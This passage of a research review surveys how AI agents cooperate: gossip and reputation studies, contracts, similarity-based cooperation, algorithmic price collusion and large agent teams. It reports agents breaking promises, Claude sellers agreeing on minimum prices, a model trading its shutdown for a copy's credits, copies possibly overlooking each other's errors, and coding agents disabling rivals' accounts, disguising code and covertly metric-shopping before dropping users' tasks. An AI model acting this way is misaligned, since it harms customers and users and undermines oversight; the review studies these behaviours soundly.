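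Tewolde cautions that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, and that reputation may have suffered because the agents had no agreed way to interpret a record. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested a version that addresses this. Their agents played the donation game and never met the same partner twice. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, so later partners saw a judgement as well as a record. In a game with no fixed end, four reasoning models never cooperated without these messages. With them, they cooperated this often:

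| | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1 (reasoning mode)** | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 98% |
| **Kimi K2** | 73% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 69% |

When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as backward reasoning predicts. They seem to cooperate only when it is in their interest. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two numbers. Even with an agreed meaning, several models still did worse than with gossip. Reputation can therefore work well among selfish models, but it seems to need shared standards for judging behaviour.

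Other recent models also respond to reputation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 61.9 with partners that had a good reputation and 41.5 with partners that had a bad one. The partner's strategy during the game had a much larger effect, which is consistent with *CoopEval*, where repetition worked better than reputation.

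### Someone has to write the contract and enforce it

An agent that proposes a contract still has to work out how the contract will change the other players' choices. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the models' proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, every model except Claude managed this only 50 to 67 percent of the time. But one good proposal was usually enough for the whole group, so the other agents only had to recognise it. The proposer also didn't have to guess what anyone wanted, because the instructions listed every player's payoffs.

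Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of identical models cross a small board of red and blue squares. Players had to pay for each coloured square with a chip of the same colour, but one player had only red chips and the other only blue. They could make non-binding promises to pay for each other's moves, and the models broke about a third of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent and Qwen3 30B broke 94 percent. Players sometimes broke a promise because they had run out of chips.

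Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into code, and the game transferred the chips automatically. These coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a language model decided at each move whether the agreement applied. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time with coded contracts, 61 percent with no contract, and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary language.

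The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and usually neither covered enough for both players to finish. But with the ordinary-language contract, the models acted as if it were sufficient and made fewer of the extra trades they needed. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if the agents rely on it too much.

Both players also need an incentive to sign a contract. On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A selfish stronger player would have little reason to agree to such a contract unless the weaker player offered it a share of the gains.

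In both studies, the experimenters' software carried out the agreed terms, so the problem of enforcing contracts between agents from different companies remains. The games in *CoopEval* also had at most four possible actions, and the software could identify each one with certainty. A contract that required an agent to do a careful job would depend on someone's judgement of its work, so it would have much of the same difficulty as reputation.

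Tewolde and colleagues haven't yet tested their mechanisms against agents built to deceive or exploit others, or checked whether the mechanisms also help agents collude against outsiders. Zhu and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind for gossip by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped helping partners who kept defecting. Constant defection made these attackers easy to identify, so an agent that cooperated just often enough to keep a good reputation would be a harder test.

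## Cooperation between copies and similar models

Contracts and mediators need someone to carry them out, but agents that make decisions in the same way might be able to cooperate without that help. Suppose two copies of an AI agent play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Both copies run the same program on the same input, so they will make the same choice. They will get either 2 each or 1 each, which looks like a good reason to cooperate.

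### Is a copy's choice evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate because its copy will make the same choice. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had performed. If the agent learned that it had cooperated, it would also learn that its copy had cooperated, so it should cooperate. According to causal decision theory, an agent should compare only what its acts bring about. Its choice doesn't affect the copy's, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so it should defect.

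Evidential theorists can point out that copies that cooperate earn twice as much as copies that defect. Causal theorists reply that evidence of a good outcome is not the same as a cause of one. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question that illustrates this reply. Suppose a gene causes both heart attacks and late waking. Waking early is then a sign of a lower risk of heart attack, but setting an alarm doesn't reduce the risk. On the causal view, cooperating with a copy to make it cooperate is the same mistake.

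The dispute is older than AI agents. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000, yet players who take only the closed box usually get the $1 million. Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that playing the prisoner's dilemma against someone similar is much the same problem.

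In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) defend the evidential side for AI. Their theoretical agents treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting, so they predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. The agents also start out favouring simple descriptions of the world, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description covers both. They therefore expect others to resemble them to some extent, and treat their own deliberation as evidence about what others will do. This is a good argument for using similarity to predict a partner, but a causal theorist can accept it and still deny that an agent should count its own choice as evidence while making that choice.

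### Choosing a rule in advance

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) avoided the dispute by asking what the agents' designers should do. Each designer chooses a policy, and each agent then sees a single number measuring how much the two policies differ. A designer's choice affects this number, and through it the other agent's behaviour, so a causal theorist has no objection.

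In one example, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Each agent's policy is a threshold. The agent sees the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no larger than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 3. If one designer lowers its agent's threshold to 0.8 to defect more often, the agents see differences between 0.2 and 1.2, so this agent cooperates 60 percent of the time and its partner 80 percent. The designer's average payoff falls to 2.8, so the change isn't worth making.

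Mutual defection is also stable, and in a more complex version of the game, neural networks that started from random behaviour ended up defecting against each other. When Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random policies, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 pairs was a little more than halfway from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for full cooperation.

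Agents that can read each other's source code don't need to be similar to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, whether or not that opponent is a copy. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If a proof existed that they cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that such a proof therefore exists. However, few companies would let a competitor's agent read their agent's code, so Oesterheld and colleagues gave agents only a measure of their similarity.

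### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned reasoning about similar partners into a definition. Suppose two players are both using strategy *x*, and one of them considers switching to *y*. Let *s* be the similarity between them, meaning the probability that the partner would make the same switch. Both playing *x* is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *y*,

*u*(*x*, *x*) ≥ *s* × *u*(*y*, *y*) + (1 − *s*) × *u*(*y*, *x*).

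Here *u*(*y*, *x*) is the payoff from playing *y* against a partner that plays *x*. At *s* = 0, the partner never follows, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium. At *s* = 1, the partner always follows, so the only equilibria are the strategies that give the highest payoff when both agents play them.

In the donation game, each player earns the benefit *b* minus the cost *c* if both help. A player that considers refusing expects its partner to refuse too with probability *s*, so refusing is worth (1 − *s*)*b*. Both helping is therefore an equilibrium when

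*b* − *c* ≥ (1 − *s*)*b*, which rearranges to *sb* ≥ *c*.

The similarity condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity *s* in place of relatedness, but it applies to a single choice rather than to which behaviour spreads over generations. Selection depends on actual relatedness, so a bacterium doesn't have to know how closely it is related to its neighbours. An agent using the similarity condition has to know or estimate *s*, and it has to treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's. A causal reasoner doesn't treat its choice this way, so it defects even at *s* = 1. An agent that overestimates *s* may help a partner that gives nothing back.

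Very little similarity can also be enough to meet the condition. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Sue can each pay $1,000 to give the other $1 million. By the formula, a similarity of 0.1 percent would be enough for both to cooperate. The paper nevertheless argues that both should defect, as causal decision theory recommends. It assumes that neither knows much about how the other makes decisions, so its conclusion applies more directly to strangers than to copies.

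Some games have no similarity equilibrium at certain levels of similarity. In the traveller's dilemma with prices from 2 to 5, none exists between 40 and 50 percent similarity. At 45 percent, two sellers who both charge 2 would each expect to earn 2.25 by switching to 5. If both charge 5, each would expect to earn 5.10 by switching to 4. The definition also covers only symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. A buyer and a seller have different options and payoffs, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one to make the same switch as the other.

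### Larger groups

With *n* agents, Kundu and colleagues proved that an agent in a similarity equilibrium can't be worse off than in the best outcome where everyone plays the same strategy by more than

(1 − *s*ⁿ⁻¹) × (its highest possible payoff − its lowest possible payoff).

The term *s*ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other agents would follow a switch. The proof assumes the worst possible result whenever any of them doesn't. At a similarity of 0.9, the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows:

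| Agents | Chance that all the others follow | Largest possible loss, as a share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 66% | 34% |
| 10 | 39% | 61% |

The actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose ten agents can each put 1 unit into a pool that grows by half before they share it equally. If one of them contributes, it expects about eight of the other nine to do the same, and its share comes to 1.37 units. Contributing is worthwhile when similarity is above 63 percent. The large losses in the table are a danger in games where a single defector can ruin the result for everyone.

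### What language models do with a similarity score

To test whether language models reason this way, Kundu and colleagues told nine of them to maximise their own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They also told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They collected ten answers at each level.

Six models always defected when the score was 0 percent and always cooperated when it was 100 percent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when the score was 80 percent, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o, the oldest model, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score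 rose.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences, because they interpreted the same score in several ways. At a similarity of 60 percent, these interpretations give different answers:

| What the model assumes about its partner | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies the model's choice 60% of the time, otherwise defects** | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| **Copies the model's choice 60% of the time, otherwise does the opposite** | 1.2 | 1.8 |
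| **Has already made its choice independently** | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 |

The first interpretation favours cooperation above 50 percent similarity, the second only above 75 percent, and the third never. GPT-5.4 mini tended to use the third, even at 100 percent similarity.

Similarity can also be a reason to expect defection, since two agents can know they will choose alike without knowing which choice to make. In one answer at 100 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that defecting was the dominant choice and that its partner would reason identically, so both would defect. Its prediction was consistent, but it never considered that if it cooperated, its partner would too.

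The models that did respond to the score seem to have been calculating their own payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, the formula's threshold fell from 50 percent to 20 or 10 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then came close to full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 percent. In the original game, Gemini switched to cooperation more sharply when it reasoned more, at around 50 percent. Self-interest was important in every model's reasoning, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. This fits Anthropic evaluations, cited by Kundu and colleagues, in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

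Cooperation was harder in a public goods game with three players, although the formula again gives a threshold of 50 percent. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42 percent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates, once similarity reached 60 percent. The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. When it described how *different* the two agents were, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

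### Scores with little behind them

A high score is a good reason to cooperate only if it reflects how the partner will behave in the game. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where their scores supposedly came from. The sources included tests of moral judgement, personality or expert knowledge, as well as coin tosses and die rolls made by an outside process and assigned to each agent.

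The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated when scores were high, even when the scores were random. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified random scores as meaningless, but when the random score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone who can present a similarity score to such models could probably get them to cooperate with a partner that will exploit them.

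Similarity scores based on models' actual answers also had problems. Kundu and colleagues calculated how often models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the scores were so low that the models nearly always defected. They then showed each model another model's answers and explanations and asked it to judge how similar the two were. This produced much higher scores, and the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 1.02 to 1.62.

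Neither method quite measures whether the partner responds to similarity in the same way, which is what matters. Whether two models agree about mathematics or moral questions doesn't determine whether they treat a partner alike. GPT-5.4 mini received high scores on most tests but always defected, so a model that cooperated with it because of those scores got 0. A partner's response to similarity is best measured in the game itself.

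With scores based on the moral and personality tests, the models achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. That is slightly above mediation's average across *CoopEval*'s four games, but in the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts all did better.

### Does this require mindreading?

Oesterheld and colleagues' threshold policies cooperate without modelling other agents' minds, since they only compare a similarity score with a threshold. They resemble greenbeard genes, except that someone else has to measure the similarity and report it honestly. Whoever does this needs much of the social understanding that the agents would otherwise need.

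A language model that reasons about a similarity score uses its own decision-making as a model of its partner's. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) call this a form of theory of mind. But a model that thinks "there is a 60 percent chance my partner will copy my choice" is predicting behaviour, which is partner inference. Mindreading involves attributing a thought to the partner, as in "my partner will also notice that defecting is dominant". In Claude's answer at 100 percent similarity, attributing such a thought led to defection.

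Agents may also be able to work out for themselves whether a partner is similar to them. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on large pretrained models consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead. The paper attributes this to the agents inferring similarity from their partner's behaviour. Kundu and colleagues note that these agents could see full histories of play, so they could have learned more about their partner than a single score would show.

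In either case, the agent needs a belief about how its partner decides, but not necessarily about what the partner wants. Cooperating on this basis is easier in a game whose rules list everyone's payoffs than between agents whose users have different, private goals. It also gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner that works differently.

### Self-interest, concern for others, or similarity

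Copies that cooperate may not be reasoning about their similarity. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that made an individual instance less likely to complete its task. The instances might have cared about each other's success, shared a goal that any of them could achieve, or found it easy to coordinate because they were alike. These explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. An agent that cares about its copy should help even when their interests conflict, while one that helps only because they share a goal should stop.

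In October 2026, Perrault and Wilder proposed telling such explanations apart by changing one condition at a time. They put models in a simulation where each instance earned credits, paid 10 per round for its upkeep, and faced permanent shutdown if its balance fell below zero. The models chose between options that affected both their own credits or tasks and those of another instance. The researchers varied three things:

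- To test for self-interest, they told some models that future partners would see their choices. A model that becomes more generous in public is probably thinking of its reputation.
- To test for concern about others, they described the same kind of copy as either a "continuation" or a "fork". Helping either should be equally useful to the model, so a difference suggests that it cares more about one.
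- To test for reasoning about similarity, they told some models that the simulation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. This should make it more attractive to cooperate with copies, whose choices are easiest to predict.

GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if this gave its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It shared more when its choices were public and became much more selfish in the repeated version, so Perrault and Wilder found no sign that it was reasoning about similarity. GLM 5.3 behaved broadly the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, whether or not its choices were public. In the repeated version, it valued credits for copies of itself more than credits for other models. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as cooperation with the partners most likely to act as it does, and saw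 such reasoning only in Fable.

A weakness of the second test is that a model might regard its continuation as its own future self, in which case accepting shutdown would be a form of self-interest. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that AI agents may not draw a sharp line between themselves and others. They also warn that current models' behaviour changes a great deal with how the task is framed. Some models recognised the simulation as a test, and GLM 5.3 mentioned this in 19 percent of its answers under the basic conditions. The method is therefore more useful so far than the results.

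### Copied minds as superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that selection could produce much stronger cooperation between copies of a brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces the behaviour of a particular human brain. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared software superorganisms to social insects.

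The argument is that superorganisms would be more productive. An owner could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, run a copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. The owner could also test copies thoroughly for loyalty and delete them before their values had time to change. If competition pushed wages down to the price of computing power, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

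Shulman also explains how concern could spread from an agent's future selves to its other copies. Suppose A cares only about its own descendants and creates two copies, B and C. If A cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other. GPT-5.6 Sol is willing to give way to a continuation but not to a fork, which falls short of this because a superorganism needs loyalty between copies that exist at the same time.

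In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that maintaining shared values takes substantial resources. Copies have to adapt to their different jobs, and their values may drift apart as they do. Deleting copies before this happens throws away much of what they have learned. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Hanson thinks that property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains with fewer resources, for instance if emulations agreed before being copied on when their lives would end. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker could cooperate somewhat more easily, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole society.

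Current AI agents meet some of Shulman's conditions, since developers can copy them exactly and stop them after each task. But copies that work for different users have different goals, even if they make decisions in the same way. Close cooperation between them could also harm other people. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users, and Tewolde argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. For example, if a company has one copy of a model check another's work, the reasoning that leads copies to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could also lead them to overlook each other's mistakes.

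## Pricing algorithms and agent teams in use

Two shops that sell the same product face a social dilemma. They earn more if both keep their prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Their customers are better off when the shops fail to cooperate. Many sellers now let software set their prices, so pricing is one of the few areas where people have been able to study cooperation that nobody designed.

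### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in simulated markets, usually with two sellers. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, which here means the prices of the last few rounds, and a column for every price it could set. Each cell contains an estimate of all future profit from setting that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates one cell:

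new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

Here *α* is the learning rate, and *δ* is below 1, so later profits count for less. The rival's price is just part of the situation, and the program has no separate estimate of the rival's strategy or goals.

Some invented profits show how such a program could learn to keep prices high:

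| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Own price is high** | 10 | 2 |
| **Own price is low** | 15 | 6 |

Suppose the rival responds to a price cut with two rounds of low prices, then returns to high ones, and *δ* is 0.9. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. Cutting it once is worth 15 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.729 × 100, or about 98. A program that overestimates the value of cutting will lower its estimate each time a cut leads to a price war. If the war lasted only one round, a cut would be worth about 101, and the high price would not last.

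Calvano and colleagues' programs learned strategies of this kind. They usually settled on prices a little below what a monopolist would charge, but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, its rivals punished it for a limited period, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody had told them to collude. Collusion decreased with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the sellers differed from each other and when the market changed randomly.

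The punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier study that Calvano and colleagues discuss, learning programs kept prices high even when they had no memory and so couldn't punish anyone. Those programs had probably just failed to find their best strategy. A firm would soon replace software that made such mistakes, but would have no reason to replace a program that colluded profitably.

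The main weakness of the result is that the programs explored widely and typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behaviour settled, although prices started to rise much earlier. Most of the ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting, so it isn't safe to assume that any two learning programs will learn to cooperate.

### Margins at German petrol stations

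Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected the stations' margins. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in signs of algorithmic pricing. A station might have adopted it because its market was already changing, so they used headquarters-level adoption decisions to account for this.

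Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. If the software had only improved demand predictions, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, therefore conclude that the software may have softened competition.

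This is stronger evidence than a simulation that such software can affect real customers, but weaker evidence of how it does so. The researchers had to infer which stations were using the software, and they couldn't tell from higher margins whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or kept prices up in some other way.

### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical barriers to collusion by Q-learning programs: they need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models, by contrast, can start setting prices from a written instruction. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites experiments in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating directly. It also cites work on a less familiar danger, in which a sales platform and its sellers separately learn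 strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight Claude agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

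Anthropic regards the price matching as collusion too. The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they were competing hard. It would help to know how far the matched prices were above wholesale, and whether agents punished others for undercutting them.

The agents in this market had separate goals, but one company made and ran them all. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies have this limitation. Real firms use different models and private prompts, update them at different times, and have different information. Anthropic likewise expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did. Anthropic's results are a reason to worry about sellers that all use the same model, but they are a poor guide to an open marketplace.

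For sellers, high prices are much like a public good. Undercutting the other sellers is a form of cheating, and a price war is a way to punish it. The conditions that make cooperation dependable elsewhere, such as repeated encounters, visible behaviour and small groups, also make collusion dependable. Contracts and mediators could stabilise a useful partnership, but they could also stabilise a cartel that raises customers' prices.

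### A thousand agents and one proof

Free-riding is much less of a problem when all the agents have the same owner and goal, but they still have to coordinate. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The work took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems.

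Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this. It linked every statement that needed a proof to the smaller statements that an agent had split it into, so any agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each statement also had its own file, which kept agents from editing the same text. There is no sign that the agents needed to understand each other better in addition to having this better record of the work.

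In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. Anthropic told one agent, the lead, to divide up the problem, and told the other 999, the helpers, to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. It gave them no other guidance on how to organise themselves. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates) as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

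Each agent worked on its own virtual machine with no internet access. The team shared two things:

- A database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. It could handle 1,000 agents writing at the same time. An agent that finds a task already claimed can move on to another without having to guess what anyone else is planning.
- A code repository, where agents submitted their proofs. They wrote these in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked each submission to the main version.

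Much of this is stigmergy, with agents coordinating through a database instead of a pheromone trail. The automatic checks also reject faulty proofs, so a helper can use another agent's theorem without judging whether that agent is careful or honest. Few jobs have checks this good. For example, no computer can confirm that a marketing plan is sound the way Lean confirms a proof.

The second team's speed can't be credited to its organisation alone, because it also used a newer model and Anthropic gave it 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in the first run. Its tools weren't designed to predict what other agents would do, and its agents weren't told to do so. But the agents were capable language models and may have thought about each other unprompted when they wrote notes or divided up tasks.

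OpenAI used an even larger team on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the agents solved this major open problem in mathematics in September 2026. According to *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026), 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, a Chinese technology report from 雷峰网, describes the process as a closed loop of construction, correction and verification. Like the Fermat team, this team therefore had a common goal and an automatic check. We can't tell from the number of agents or the hours they worked whether they modelled each other, and a loop of this kind could work with or without such modelling.

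### Working together or keeping apart

In one of Anthropic's August experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens. Roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the parts of the code where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Within those parts, the two methods seemed about equally efficient. But the team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this behaviour to become more valuable.

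If an agent on this task misses a flaw, nobody else's work suffers. Writing one large program together is harder because the parts depend on each other. Anthropic therefore asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and a change counted only once somebody had merged it into the main version. With 80 agents, the two oldest models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its work.

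Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Still, agents that keep to separate files can avoid the need for social understanding, as long as somebody can divide the job cleanly. An agent that has to change another agent's code needs at least to know what that agent is using it for.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 out of 30 agents each created a separate copy of the code and gave it the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity kept asking it to run their jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Modelling the other agents might have helped, but a queue would also have helped.

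### Failures blamed on poor understanding

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of teams of language models at work and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. About 44 percent of the failures came from the system's design, 32 percent from how agents dealt with each other, and 24 percent from poor checking of results.

Cemri and colleagues link the failures between agents to a collapse of theory of mind, but the proportions give this only limited support. The most common failure in that group, at 13.2 percent of all failures, is an agent acting inconsistently with its own reasoning, which can happen without it misunderstanding anyone. The rest of the group makes up about 19 percent of all failures, and some of those may have had other causes. Redesigning the systems without changing the models improved results by up to 15.6 percent,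 so part of the problem was in the design. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the proportions may have changed since.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "deficient theory of mind" among six ways in which a team of agents within one organisation can fail. In its example, an agent at a retail company predicts that demand for retro game consoles will rise by 300 percent. A second agent orders a huge number of consoles, assuming that prices will stay the same. A third raises the price by 250 percent, and demand collapses just as the stock arrives.

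The example is invented, and Reid and colleagues say there is little data on real failures, partly because companies have reason to keep them quiet. The company could also solve the problem without either agent modelling the other's mind, by having the pricing agent set the price before the other agent places its order. That fix depends on someone noticing in advance that the two decisions affect each other, and nobody will foresee every such case.

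Reid and colleagues suggest testing for the problem by having each agent predict what the others will do and comparing the predictions with what happens. This would show which agents misunderstand their partners, but not whether better predictions improve the team's work. In Szlatincsán and colleagues' household simulation, requiring predictions generally made teams less successful.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows something closer to a failure of mindreading. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were each known to only one agent. To succeed, an agent had to realise that the others didn't know what it knew, and the others had to take its information seriously. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36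 percent for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Requiring agents to list all their facts before the discussion starts might solve much of this problem, at least when there are few enough facts to list.

Partner inference would be enough in another of the experiments, where an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had warned the agents that a source might be unreliable, but an agent could do well by ignoring any scout that two others had contradicted, without working out why it lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

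### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. The agents quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

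Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the rest or didn't end. The agents reached truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Some then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

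Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers how others see the situation, and blames the worst behaviour on a repeated failure to consider others' goals. The agents did attribute an intention to their rivals, but the wrong one. An agent that attributed no intentions might still have kept overwriting the others' work, but it would have had no reason to retaliate. A lock that let only one agent change the program would have prevented the fight, but the agents would still have disagreed.

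Better social understanding had other uses too. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a speed contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The other two accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them. This ended the conflict between the agents, but none of the three users had agreed to the contest.

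Mythos 5 differs from the older models in much more than its ability to understand others, so comparing them can't isolate what that ability contributes. The same problem affects every team described here, because nobody appears to have run a deployed team both with and without mindreading. The Fermat team succeeded, but its agents may have modelled each other constantly or hardly at all.
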